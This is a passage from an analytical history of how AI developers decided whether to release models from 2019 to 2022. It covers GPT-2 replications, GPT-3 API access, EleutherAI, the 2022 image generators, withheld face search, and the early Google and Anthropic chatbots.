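Leahy's first measurements had looked better because he had tested the model partly on text it had seen in training. He now thought it wrote worse than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and that his main mistake was using too little training data.

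Leahy gave two reasons for withholding even this weak model. Someone might use it to build a better model with less computing than starting from scratch. Publishing it would also undermine what he had just written about cooperation. In a comment he called the decision "mostly symbolic". He believed he had found the faults in how he had trained the model and could fix them easily, but he stopped working on it.

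### How far Leahy deferred

Leahy had the finished model and had set a date to publish it. He thought the danger was smaller than OpenAI did, even after the call with its staff. He would have published the model if OpenAI had never expressed concern. He therefore meets all three conditions for deference, and he left an unusually complete record of how he came to defer.

Persuasion still played a large part in Leahy's decision to defer. Clark only partly persuaded him that GPT-2 was dangerous, but Shlegeris persuaded him that researchers should hold back when a colleague is worried, whether or not the worry is justified. Shlegeris and Leahy both thought that publishing would do little direct harm, but they agreed that Leahy shouldn't do it.

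Leahy's decision depended on OpenAI's request for time, even if it can be described as persuasion throughout. He had come to see a harm he had overlooked, the damage to a young norm, and was acting on his own revised estimate, but that harm existed only because of the request. If OpenAI had withdrawn its warning in late June, there would have been no norm to break and Leahy could have published on 1 July as planned.

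He gave up some fame and the use of two months' work by holding back, but this protected very little. He had already published his code, which he said would run without changes, and a model slightly larger than the biggest OpenAI had released by then. Anyone with enough computing power could have continued from there.

One online commenter offered a less flattering explanation, arguing that Leahy gave way because important people had treated him with respect, and that he would have published out of spite if the same arguments had come with insults. The commenter added that the model had turned out not to work, which must have been embarrassing, and that a principled essay about withholding it was the most dignified way out.

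Another participant replied that the order of events was evidence against this. Leahy received the most flattering attention during his hour with OpenAI, but he changed his mind only later, because of the argument about norms. He had also promised to read every response, including rude ones from strangers. As for the embarrassment, Leahy said the model's failure had made him more inclined to publish, since a weak model was safer to release.

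The reply is good but incomplete, because Leahy greatly admired the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the call that changed his mind also came from people whose opinion mattered to him. Courtesy was probably necessary to get Leahy to listen to the arguments, but it was not sufficient, since OpenAI had been just as courteous. Publicity also mattered. Shlegeris confirmed that he would not have contacted Leahy if the plan to publish had not been public, so if Leahy had quietly emailed OpenAI instead, he might never have heard the argument that changed his mind.

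Leahy later worked with EleutherAI, a group that set out to publish a model like GPT-3, so he had not become an opponent of open models.

### The Brown replication

On 22 August, ten weeks after Leahy decided to withhold his copy of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own. They had rebuilt the full GPT-2 by adapting the code of Zellers's model. OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter version only two days earlier. According to Shevlane, the Brown model was slightly worse than the full GPT-2 on most tests but better than the 774-million version, and it was the first model of roughly that strength that anyone could download.

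Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that OpenAI's delay made sense only if copying GPT-2 took rare expertise. They reasoned that since two students with no experience of language models had managed it, many other people could too. They added that the best tools for spotting machine-written text were language models, so releasing one would help defenders, while malicious people could build their own anyway.

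They estimated that training the model took about $50,000 of computing, which Google had again provided free. The whole project used around $500,000 because they trained ten models, though the first turned out to be the best. They originally printed the larger figure but removed it after a reader pointed out that few people have half a million dollars to spare. Gokaslan told Shevlane that someone willing to wait more than a month could train the model for under $10,000.

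Like the French physicists of 1939, the Brown students reasoned that someone else was bound to publish. They were right, since a larger model followed within weeks. Their argument is weak, though, where it claims that many people could have published, because not everyone who could was willing to. Leahy could have fixed his model and chose not to, and several companies had models they hadn't released. As the unilateralist's curse predicts, publication required only one willing team.

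OpenAI also missed a chance to argue with Gokaslan and colleagues. They write that they tried several times to reach the GPT-2 researchers with technical questions, but nobody answered. They did not write to the policy team about their plan to publish, so they never had the kind of conversation that Leahy had. By November relations were friendlier, and OpenAI thanked Leahy, Gokaslan and Cohen in its report for their comments on a draft.

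The same Google programme had supplied the computing for Leahy, and Google's cloud business also supported Zellers's team and, later, a team at the software company Salesforce. According to Gokaslan, Google was competing with Nvidia and wanted to show that its own chips were the easiest way to train large language models. After the fuss over Leahy, the Google team asked the Brown students to publish quietly.

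### What the other builders did

The clearest case of deference in 2019 came from AI21, an Israeli company that had trained a model similar to GPT-2. In a post, the company wrote that people were overstating the risk of fake news compared with the benefits of better writing tools, and doubted that suppressing the technology would work. But it said that it respected colleagues who had thought hard about the matter, and "we are following their lead regarding release policy for now". Developers rarely state such disagreement publicly and then hold back anyway. It is hard to tell how much AI21 gave up, since a company can make money from writing tools without publishing the weights behind them.

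Hugging Face, a company committed to open AI software, also said in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff gave Shevlane different reasons: a release would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work Hugging Face had borrowed from heavily, and everyone expected the full model soon anyway. These reasons reflect professional courtesy and would have applied equally to a harmless model.

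Zellers's team, from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, published a paper in late May on Grover, a model designed to write fake news so that researchers could learn to detect it. Readers in the team's experiments found Grover's propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team released smaller versions of the model, the training code and its detectors, but withheld the largest generator from the public.

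Zellers was not worried about the model, because he thought the detectors were an adequate defence. He complained that scientists could not study OpenAI's model while it was withheld. So he sent the largest Grover to researchers who emailed him, after looking them up on Google. He told Shevlane that he had not published it straight away because other researchers did think such models dangerous, and publishing might "rub people the wrong way". He was partly deferring to their caution and partly trying to avoid a quarrel. In September, once other large models were available, the team published the full Grover without waiting for OpenAI.

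That same month Salesforce published CTRL, which at 1.6 billion parameters was slightly larger than GPT-2. Users could also steer it more precisely, for instance by asking for text in the style of an online forum for conspiracy theories. Some critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to control to be useful to propagandists, and CTRL removed much of that difficulty. Salesforce's *Introducing a Conditional Transformer Language Model for Controllable Generation* compares the release to security research, where defenders need the same tools as attackers. The company had consulted its own ethics advisers and the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, but not OpenAI's policy team. Its researchers had considered the case for holding back and rejected it, arguing in the accompanying paper that scientists' voluntary moratoriums could not adequately control misuse.

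In August, Nvidia announced Megatron-LM, an 8.3-billion-parameter model more than five times the size of GPT-2. It published the training code but kept the weights. The senior OpenAI interviewee told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity after the alarm over GPT-2. This account is second-hand and comes from someone with an interest in OpenAI appearing influential, but it fits Nvidia's business. The company sells more chips when it publishes code that helps customers train enormous models, but not when it gives away a finished model. Gokaslan remarked that a high-school student with the code and enough money could have trained such a model.

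Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success that kept comparable models away from malicious users for between four and seven months. He thinks the structure of the field made a longer delay unlikely. Almost everything a team needs to rebuild a model is already in published papers, researchers earn their reputations by publishing, and university departments cannot easily stop them. The papers accepted at one major conference in 2020 came from nearly 500 organisations. Companies are better placed to hold back because they review papers before publication and employ lawyers, press officers and policy staff who worry about consequences.

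This explains Nvidia's caution and the Brown release well enough. It is a weaker explanation for Salesforce, which published despite having advisers and a review process, and for Leahy, who had no employer to restrain him.

### Why OpenAI kept to its schedule

By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in early November, withholding it did little to keep similar models from the public. The Brown model had been available for ten weeks and CTRL for nearly two months. Google's T5, which came out in October with up to 11 billion parameters, was larger than either, though designed more for tasks such as translation and summarising than for free composition.

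OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had continued with its plan to give the field "a test case of a full staged release process". The last few weeks of delay therefore served almost entirely to set a precedent, since publishing everything in September would have ended the experiment early and stopping at 774 million parameters would have left it unfinished.

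OpenAI's evidence also supported release. In Cornell's survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.07 for the 355-million version, so releasing the full model would make publicly available text generators only slightly more convincing. OpenAI had built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. The Middlebury team had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had found no strong evidence of actual misuse.

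That finding has limits, because Solaiman and colleagues watched public forums, where unskilled troublemakers gather, and they say a government or a sophisticated criminal group could have escaped their notice. They also found that talk of misusing GPT-2 had died down by mid-May, and they attribute the talk to press coverage of the original announcement. OpenAI's warning had thus drawn some attention to the misuse it was meant to prevent, though the people discussing it showed little ability to carry it out.

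OpenAI's public account gave the competing models a small role, but the senior interviewee admitted to Shevlane that the number of similar models had contributed to the decision. The two explanations are compatible. Once anyone could download an equivalent, OpenAI had little safety reason to withhold its own, and the wish to finish the experiment decided only the timing. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 review of release methods, says that thorough research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years, so it may not be finished in the roughly six months that rivals needed to catch up.

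### Clark's second thoughts

Clark (2024), who by then worked at the AI company Anthropic, marked GPT-2's fifth anniversary in his newsletter, *Import AI 375*. He describes the people behind GPT-2 as "wild-eyed technologists" who had used it to make "some very confident claims" about safety and policy. This is harsher than the record supports, since OpenAI had openly said in its announcement that it was unsure about the decision. But OpenAI had also listed specific uses it feared, and the flood of fake text did not come as soon as the alarm implied.

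The essay attributes the error largely to timing. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes its comparison to a financial traders' saying that the market can stay irrational longer than you can stay solvent. A person may correctly predict what will happen and still be badly wrong about when. Willison adds that by 2024 anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for about $20, and that much larger models were freely available.

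This matters for the argument that persuaded Leahy. Shlegeris and OpenAI's staff thought 2019 was a good time to start practising restraint because little is lost by practising on a harmless model. But people also learn to discount later warnings when one comes years too early, and neither Leahy nor OpenAI could know whether the field would learn restraint or learn to ignore the next warning.

Clark had also become warier of acting on a single confident forecast of danger. In the passage reproduced in *GPT2 five years on*, he says he now prefers a few policies that would be useful in any future to policies designed for one particular future. He objects to licences for AI developers, measures that would make it harder to release large open models, and a worldwide halt in development, partly because governments rarely give back powers they gain. Of the proposals in the 2019 announcement, he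 still defends the least noticed, which was that governments should monitor the effects of AI and measure how quickly its capabilities improve.

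## Language and image models: withheld by some, released by others, 2020 to 2022

In May 2020, six months after the last GPT-2 release, OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI kept the weights and announced no plan to publish them. On 11 June, it launched a service that let customers' software send text to GPT-3 and get a continuation back. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) pointed out that OpenAI had once withheld a text generator for fear of misuse and now wanted to sell one.

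### Selling access to GPT-3

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the weights. Sales would help pay for its research. Few organisations could afford to run such a large model. OpenAI could also respond more easily to misuse of a service, which "feels inherently safer". Its staff reviewed each customer's product before launch and were warier of products that let people generate unlimited text on any subject. They cut off customers who used GPT-3 for harassment or spam.

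All three reasons supported withholding GPT-3's weights. A company that feared misuse would have kept them, but so would one that thought the model harmless and wanted to protect its sales. When OpenAI withheld GPT-2, it had no product to protect and lost goodwill among researchers. Restricting access to GPT-3 was also how it made money, and in September it licensed the model to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. The reviews are some evidence of real caution, since they slowed sales, but any company might vet its customers to protect its reputation.

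AI21's conduct also no longer showed whether it was deferring to anyone. In 2019 it had said it was following OpenAI's lead, even though it thought the risk was overstated. By 2021 it was selling access to Jurassic-1-Jumbo, a model of about GPT-3's size, and keeping the weights private. *Publication decisions for large language models*, a study of nine such models, attributes this mainly to AI21's business of providing trained models as a service.

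Google's language models are a better test, because in this period Google neither published nor sold its most capable ones. Iulia Turc, a former Google Research engineer, told the study's author that ethical concerns were "the single most important reason" and that her managers were genuinely worried. She also said Google hesitated to use such models even in its internal products. A company that is only guarding a trade secret has no reason to avoid using it internally, so if Turc is right, Google's caution was real. It was also Google's own, since nothing in her account suggests Google was acting on OpenAI's judgment.

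### Leahy and EleutherAI

In July 2020, a year after deciding to withhold his copy of GPT-2, Leahy founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It was an online group of volunteers who wanted to rebuild GPT-3 in the open. Leahy still had access to the free Google computing he had used for GPT-2. In its history of that first year, EleutherAI wrote that the founders had nothing better to do at the height of the pandemic and didn't expect to get very far.

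EleutherAI's volunteers began by assembling a large collection of text, because OpenAI had not released its training data. In January 2021 CoreWeave, a company that rents out computing power, promised them the chips for a model as large as GPT-3. It didn't charge them, but asked for public thanks, an easier-to-run version of the model, and publication of the weights. Stella Biderman, one of the group's leading members, told the volunteers that CoreWeave was excited about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". EleutherAI published models of up to 2.7 billion parameters in March 2021, one of 6 billion in June and one of 20 billion in February 2022, but never one as large as GPT-3.

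EleutherAI defended the project in 2021 in *Why release a large language model*. It argued mainly that some safety research is impossible without the weights of a large model, because researchers need to look inside a model to learn how it works and some abilities appear only in large models. GPT-3 had existed for a year without catastrophe, so the group was confident that models of that size could not end the world. It wanted to study them before more dangerous ones arrived.

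EleutherAI also estimated that more than 99% of the damage was done when OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, which showed that a simple method kept working as models grew. It expected nearly all the harm to come from a few very dangerous actors who could afford to build their own models. Finally, it argued that restricting language models would not fix the public's susceptibility to disinformation, which cheap troll farms already exploited. It saw signs of "security theatre" in the scare, since selling access cost large companies "little to nothing" and let them say they had contributed to safety.

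Leahy had believed much of this in 2019, but had held back because Shlegeris convinced him that researchers should respect a colleague's request for time. EleutherAI's essay doesn't address that argument. This may be because there was no longer such a request, since OpenAI wasn't asking for time to study GPT-3 before releasing it. The charge of security theatre suggests another possible reason, that a rival has less reason to defer to caution that also earns money. OpenAI had not withdrawn its warning about misuse, but the warning had become harder to trust.

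The claim that 99% of the damage was already done is too strong. *Publication decisions for large language models* estimates that the technical settings in OpenAI's paper shortened EleutherAI's work on its 20-billion-parameter model by about two weeks, while having OpenAI's training code would have saved about two months. These are one researcher's highly uncertain guesses, but they suggest that what OpenAI withheld mattered. Open models comparable to GPT-3 appeared about two years after it. EleutherAI was right that several companies had built large models by 2021, but most of those companies also withheld the weights, so a would-be propagandist could not download their models.

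### EleutherAI's limit

EleutherAI said that it would not release "a truly unprecedentedly large model", because nobody could know what such a system might do. Its example was a model with one quadrillion parameters, nearly 6,000 times as many as GPT-3. A group of volunteers could not have built a model that large, so the promise did not restrict what EleutherAI could release.

EleutherAI set this limit out of its own caution, and would have applied it whether or not OpenAI was worried. Because the group published only the kind of model that someone else had already built, the leading companies still decided when a new level of ability would first exist. EleutherAI ignored their views on who should have it afterwards, so this was a weak form of deference at most. The limit also rose whenever a company trained a larger model, even one that the company considered too dangerous to publish.

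Leahy changed course again in 2022, when he co-founded Conjecture, an AI safety company that kept its models private by default, while EleutherAI continued publishing.

### The image generators of 2022

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description. In 2022 several developers built models that could produce images that could pass for photographs, and within a few months they made very different decisions about releasing them.

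| Date in 2022 | Developer | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI | Announces DALL-E 2, open to a small group of trusted users |
| 18 May | OpenAI | Begins admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list |
| May | Google | Describes Imagen and declines to release it |
| June | Google | Describes Parti and declines to release it |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Starts inviting a million people and charging for extra images |
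| 22 August | Stability AI | Publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Drops the waiting list |
| 2 November | Google | Previews two narrow public demonstrations |
| 3 November | OpenAI | Lets developers build DALL-E 2 into their own products |

OpenAI said it was going slowly in order to learn. In February it had asked about 25 outside researchers to look for flaws. They named targeted harassment as a principal concern and recommended removing the ability to generate realistic faces. According to the Washington Post's *AI-generated images, like DALL-E, spark rival brands and controversy*, OpenAI refused because its technology chief, Mira Murati, thought that without faces the company would never learn how to offer them safely. Instead, it asked early users not to share pictures with realistic faces.

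By May those users had made three million images. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that OpenAI's systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images downloaded or shared, and that reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those flagged as violations. The figures are reassuring about people OpenAI had chosen and was monitoring, but they are weak evidence of how other people would use the system.

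Google's restraint went further. Google Research's *Imagen* reports that human judges preferred its images to DALL-E 2's, so poor results were not the reason for withholding it. Its researchers said they withheld the model and its code because people might misuse it and because it had absorbed prejudices from its training data, part of which came from LAION-400M, a collection known to contain pornography and racist slurs. In tests, Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. Google also withheld Parti's model, code and data until it had "further safeguards in place", 9to5Google reported.

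None of these reasons refers to OpenAI's judgment. Google cited its own tests and data, and it kept refusing public access while OpenAI was admitting users. Both companies were holding back, but separately and with different ideas of how much restraint was needed.

Stability AI, a London start-up led by Emad Mostaque, disagreed with both. It had trained Stable Diffusion on images from a larger LAION collection, so it had a similar data problem to Google's, but it chose to release the model. It gave the model to researchers early in August and to everyone on the 22nd, after the weights had leaked. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two safeguards: a licence that made users responsible for legal and ethical use, and a filter for unwanted images. Users could easily adjust the filter, and anyone running the model on their own computer could switch it off. Mostaque told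 the Washington Post that OpenAI's restrictions were a "paternalistic approach of not trusting users".

### What one release did to the others' caution

OpenAI, Google and Midjourney, a start-up that had opened its own image service in July, all kept their weights private. If the developers had voted that summer on whether to publish a strong image generator, most would probably have voted against it. But Stability AI did not need anyone's consent to release its model in August, and after that a person who wanted a fake photograph of a classmate could use that model to make one, whatever rules the other companies set.

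From then on, withholding a model protected the public only to the extent that the model was better than Stable Diffusion. Google could still keep its name off harmful pictures and avoid spreading its own model's stereotypes, but it could no longer keep realistic image generation away from people who would abuse it.

In *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*, the MIT researchers Casper, Christoffersen and Yew hold OpenAI partly responsible for the copycat. They credit OpenAI with careful filters, but point out that it published many details of its method and proved that such a model was possible, which made copies easier to fund. OpenAI's report on the risks barely mentioned copies, although outsiders had copied its earlier models. Stability AI never had to accept OpenAI's terms of use, because it never used OpenAI's model.

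Casper and colleagues probably overstate DALL-E 2's role in this. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits DALL-E 2 and Imagen as influences, but says the model builds on earlier work by researchers at a Munich university and the company Runway, who led the project. An open model of this kind might therefore have appeared in 2022 even if OpenAI had published nothing. The work was also cheap by large companies' standards. Mostaque told Mercury in *Emad Mostaque, unleashing AI* (2022) that he had spent $600,000 of his own money on the computers for the launch.

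It is less certain that Stable Diffusion's release made OpenAI relax its rules. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) credits better filters and new ways of detecting misuse, and does not mention competitors. The company had been admitting more people since May, and in June, two months before Stable Diffusion came out, it had begun to let users share realistic faces. Yet about four weeks after the release it allowed users to upload and edit pictures of real people, which it had refused in July, and about a week later it dropped the waiting list. OpenAI might have made these changes because it was learning from experience or because it was losing users to a free rival, and the timing fits both explanations. It did not publish the weights of DALL-E 2, which were still worth money to it.

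Google barely opened Imagen to the public. Its two November demonstrations let people design a city or a small monster, but neither accepted free-form descriptions. Slashdot's *Google's Text-To-Image AI Model Imagen* carried a report that contrasted this with the rush by OpenAI and Stability AI to sell their models. If Google had been withholding Imagen only because others were holding back, it should have opened access in September. Its concerns about bias and its own reputation did not depend on what Stability AI did, and they continued after Stability AI released its model.

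### The outsiders' case

Restricting access to models also helped motivate other groups to make theirs available. The Meta researchers who shared a GPT-3-sized model in May 2022 wrote that restricted access had held back work on bias and toxicity. BigScience, the research collaboration that released its model BLOOM a few months later, complained that only a few companies could fully use large language models and said it wanted "to change this status quo". *Publication decisions for large language models* calls this a "reactive push" for openness.

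The researchers had good reason to complain about their access to GPT-3. OpenAI's programme for academics had tens of thousands of applicants by September 2020 and was admitting very few. Researchers using the paid service could see GPT-3's answers but not its inner workings. Biderman later told the US Senate that EleutherAI's founders had felt that withholding GPT-3 stifled research into its limitations and biases. A leading developer that wants outsiders to respect its caution could reduce their motive to build their own version by giving more of them proper access.

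Mostaque objected to the power that withholding gave a few companies. In January 2023 he told Smith (2023), in *OpenAI's actions 'fundamentally wrong', says Stability AI's Emad Mostaque*, that OpenAI had blocked everyone in Ukraine from its tools. If it were the only provider, he said, a whole country under attack would have no access. OpenAI replied that conditions in some countries made it hard to offer the service in keeping with its mission. The example is strong because a company's private rules shut out people who had done nothing wrong. Fortune (2023) also quoted Mostaque as saying that there "shouldn't have to be a need for trust" in developers, since anyone can examine an open model and criticise its makers.

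The unilateralist's curse only partly fits this disagreement, because the two sides differed on more than their estimates of risk. Mostaque counted control by a few companies as a harm in itself, so better evidence about fake images would not necessarily have changed his mind. He also had a financial interest in open release, much as OpenAI had one in restricting access. Stability AI raised $101 million two months after the release and planned to charge businesses for customised versions of its free models.

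On deception, he argued that fake images were coming anyway and that people would adjust. He said in the Taipei Times (2022) that they would see a scandalous picture and assume "it's probably just created". He may be right about political fakes, though people would then have less reason to believe real pictures. But skepticism does not help someone whose face appears in fake pornography, because the pictures are humiliating even when every viewer knows they are fake.

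### Harm from open image models

Pornography was the foreseeable danger. Casper and colleagues cite an estimate that, before these models appeared, 96% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and almost all showed women. Earlier methods needed skill or many pictures of the victim, but with Stable Diffusion and the free tools that followed it, three to five pictures were enough. Within weeks of the release, users had made degrading images of the climate activist Greta Thunberg, and Reddit had closed several forums for AI-generated pornography because they broke its rules on intimate images made without consent.

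Safeguards on hosted services also failed. A Washington Post reporter got DALL-E 2 to edit photographs of Mark Zuckerberg and to depict protesters breaking down the White House gates, both against the rules. But Casper and colleagues knew of no clear case of anyone getting it to produce especially offensive images, and OpenAI could ban users who tried.

These harms weaken EleutherAI's reasoning when it is applied to images. The group had assumed that a few capable actors would do nearly all the damage and would build their own models anyway. However, many harassers could never train a model but can download one.

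Mostaque at first blamed users, who he said "should be ashamed". In November 2022, Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Mostaque told Mercury that the main purpose was to make it harder to generate sexual images of children. Its developers had come to share part of their rivals' caution, for their own reason. Many users were furious, but they could keep using the first version, which Stability AI could not recall.

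In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks child sexual abuse imagery, reported finding more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them, chosen as most likely to be criminal, and judged that nearly 3,000 broke British law. Offenders could download everything they needed and generate the images offline, where no company could monitor them or close their accounts.

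## Products large companies declined to launch: face search, chatbots and voice cloning, 2011 to 2024

Google kept its image generator closed even after a free rival appeared. For years it had also withheld software that could identify a stranger from a photograph. But when OpenAI released a chatbot in late 2022, Google announced its own within ten weeks. Other large companies held back similar products in this period, with no known agreement among them, and their restraint also lasted in some cases but not in others. How much a company stood to lose by waiting explains much of the difference.

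### Face search at Google and Facebook

A face search tool compares a photograph with a large collection of labelled pictures and returns a name. Google could build one by 2010, but it had just angered Gmail users by exposing their contacts through a social network called Buzz. Google put the technology on hold for further testing, according to IT Pro's *Google keeping face recognition under wraps over privacy criticisms*. But in March 2011 the Google engineer Hartmut Neven said in CNN's *Google making app that would identify people's faces* that face recognition would come out "once we have acceptable privacy models in place". Google planned to add the feature to a phone app that already recognised buildings and paintings, and it would have named only people who had submitted their own pictures.

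Two months later Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt, said the company was unlikely to build a database of faces because that would cross "the creepy line". Consumer Watchdog's *Should you believe what Eric Schmidt says, or what Google does?* quotes him as telling a conference on 31 May, "We actually built that technology and we withheld it."

Schmidt gave one reason that concerned the danger to strangers and two that concerned Google's own interests. He said that people could use the technology in a very bad way. He also feared that making it popular would lead governments to pass broad laws with unintended consequences, according to IAPP's *Schmidt* (2011), a note from an association of privacy professionals. A few years later, The Hill reported, he mentioned the decision alongside the heavy criticism Google received. All of this comes from Schmidt's public remarks. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign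 group, advised readers to judge Google by its actions instead, though on face search, at least, Google did what he said.

"Some company, by the way, is going to cross that line," he predicted, according to Newser's *Google* (2011). The French physicists of 1939 and the Brown students of 2019 took the same kind of forecast as a reason to publish, but Google apparently just didn't want to be the company that crossed it.

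Facebook's engineers built a comparable tool, and there is some internal evidence of why the company didn't release it. At a company meeting in 2021, Andrew Bosworth, later the chief technology officer, discussed software that could identify someone at a dinner party. He called it "hugely controversial" and said the company needed to debate wide access with the public, according to an IAPP summary of a New York Times report. His remarks concern how people would react and don't show that he thought the tool too dangerous.

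Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who uncovered much of this history, told the Harvard Gazette (2023) that technology companies "had all agreed" nobody should build a face search app. She seems to have meant that they shared an opinion, since no pact has come to light. In an interview carried by the radio station KUNC (2023), she also said executives at companies that had the technology were reluctant to release it. Google and Facebook each held back because of their own worries.

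In *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, published on 18 January 2020, Hill (2020) revealed that a start-up called Clearview AI was selling police forces the kind of face search Schmidt had ruled out. Clearview had copied more than three billion images from the public web without the consent of the people in them. Hill later told EFF, a digital rights group, that the collection had reached 30 billion and was growing by about 75 million a day.

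The law professor Woodrow Hartzog concluded that companies' efforts to police themselves had failed and that "those dams are breaking because there is so much money on the table". Stanford CIS's *The Secretive Company That Might End Privacy as We Know It*, which excerpts Hill's article, also quotes the privacy lawyer Al Gidari, who expected many more such companies because "there is no monopoly on math". They were right about the technology, but Google and Facebook had still not released their tools in 2023. In November 2021 Facebook also shut down its older system for suggesting names for faces in users' photographs, after agreeing to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois lawsuit over it. Clearview had removed most of the protection that the large companies' restraint gave the public. But because it sold to police forces and they sold to advertisers, it gave them no commercial reason to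 launch.

### Police contracts in June 2020

Unlike Google, Amazon already sold face recognition to the police, and it had defended the product for two years. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's system, Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that the testers had set the confidence threshold too low. In 2019 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that Rekognition mistook the sex of darker-skinned women about 31% of the time, and Amazon disputed their methods.

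Three companies then changed their face recognition policies in four days. On 8 June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose face recognition and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling. On 10 June Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year. On 11 June Microsoft said it had not sold the technology to American police departments and would not until a national law governed it.

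Amazon meets two of the conditions for deference. It could have kept selling the product, and it had consistently rated the risk lower than its critics did. But in its short statement, Amazon said only that Congress seemed ready to regulate and that a one-year pause might give Congress time to do so. It didn't concede that the product was unsafe or mention IBM.

In 2019 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, disclosed that the company had refused to sell face recognition to a California police force because it feared that the errors would mainly affect women and minorities. Amazon kept selling its own system to police, which suggests that a rival's judgment of the risk was not enough to change its policy. Public pressure better explains Amazon's pause in June 2020, which came during the largest wave of protest against the police in decades. IBM's letter may have determined the date, since it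 left Amazon as the most prominent seller. This is an inference from timing, because Amazon has not published its deliberations.

The suspension cost Amazon little revenue. The sheriff's office in Oregon that had been the best-known police customer for Rekognition paid a few dollars a month for it. In May 2021 Amazon extended the suspension indefinitely. IBM had more difficulty with its position when a large contract was at stake. In 2023 it signed a £54.7 million contract to build a biometrics system for the British government that would include face matching for the police, and it maintained that this was consistent with its promise.

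### LaMDA, 2018 to 2022

Google's chatbot began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. The fullest account of why the public did not get to use it is *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report carried by Fox Business and based on interviews with current and former employees.

De Freitas's team described the chatbot, then called Meena, in a 2020 paper. They wanted to release it, at least in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. OpenAI had hoped its example would encourage caution, but the team used it as an argument for release. Google's leadership refused on the grounds that Meena did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness, according to Gaurav Nemade, its first product manager. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the design behind most modern language models, joined the project,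 and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. He and De Freitas asked Google to let outside researchers try it, to build it into the company's voice assistant and to offer a public demonstration. Executives declined each time. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, personally asked the two to stay but would not promise a release, and they left in late 2021 to found their own chatbot company.

The people interviewed for the report said that, besides safety, executives worried about Google's reputation and the search advertising that brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion. Nemade told Kantrowitz, in *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, that leaders were always thinking about public relations. They remembered Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users got it to praise Hitler. According to ITC.ua, Mustafa Suleyman, who worked on LaMDA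 before leaving Google, has said that the company was split roughly in half, with one side convinced that the program would never be safe.

Pichai's own explanation is about quality. According to PPC Land, he said in April 2026 that the version he had seen internally was "a lot more toxic" than the one Google showed the public, and that years of measuring search results had given the company a higher bar for releases. This fits the other accounts, because a company with a trusted product has more to lose from a chatbot that insults people. From August 2022, Google let the public try LaMDA only in a few structured scenarios.

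None of the interviewees described Google as following another company's judgment. The closest thing to an outside influence was Microsoft's Tay, but that was persuasion rather than deference, because Tay provided evidence about chatbots.

### Claude, 2022

Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, also had a chatbot before ChatGPT was released. Reuters reported that the company trained the first version of Claude in early 2022, while Perrigo wrote in *Inside Anthropic*, a 2024 TIME profile, that it had just finished training that summer. The company then had about 50 employees. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to keep Claude for internal safety testing because he did not want to set off a race to build larger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," he told Perrigo, adding that it was "not totally clear-cut".

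He described a danger that came less from what people would do with Claude than from how rival companies would respond to it. This reason differed from all of Google's and was Anthropic's own, so the two companies were again holding back independently.

Amodei was blunter in February 2026, saying on a podcast reported by NDTV that waiting had been "very commercially expensive" and had probably lost Anthropic the lead among consumers. In return, he said, "probably the world gained a few months".

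Reported events at OpenAI make that gain look smaller. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reports, citing four people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, immediately ordered a competing product. The full story, carried by Inside Retail, adds that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant in March 2023 with its next model, GPT-4, until rumours about Anthropic in mid-November 2022 changed that plan. One of the people recalled that staff suddenly had two weeks to release a product.

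If this is right, the rumour brought ChatGPT forward by about four months. Anthropic had not released Claude, but OpenAI seems to have learned that it existed without learning that Anthropic meant to hold it back. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model predicts trouble in this situation, where teams know one another's capabilities and care who wins. Amodei's claim can still be true. A company able to ship a chatbot in two weeks could have responded to a summer launch of Claude by the autumn, so waiting probably delayed the race by some months. A public promise to wait might have delayed it further, if OpenAI had believed it.

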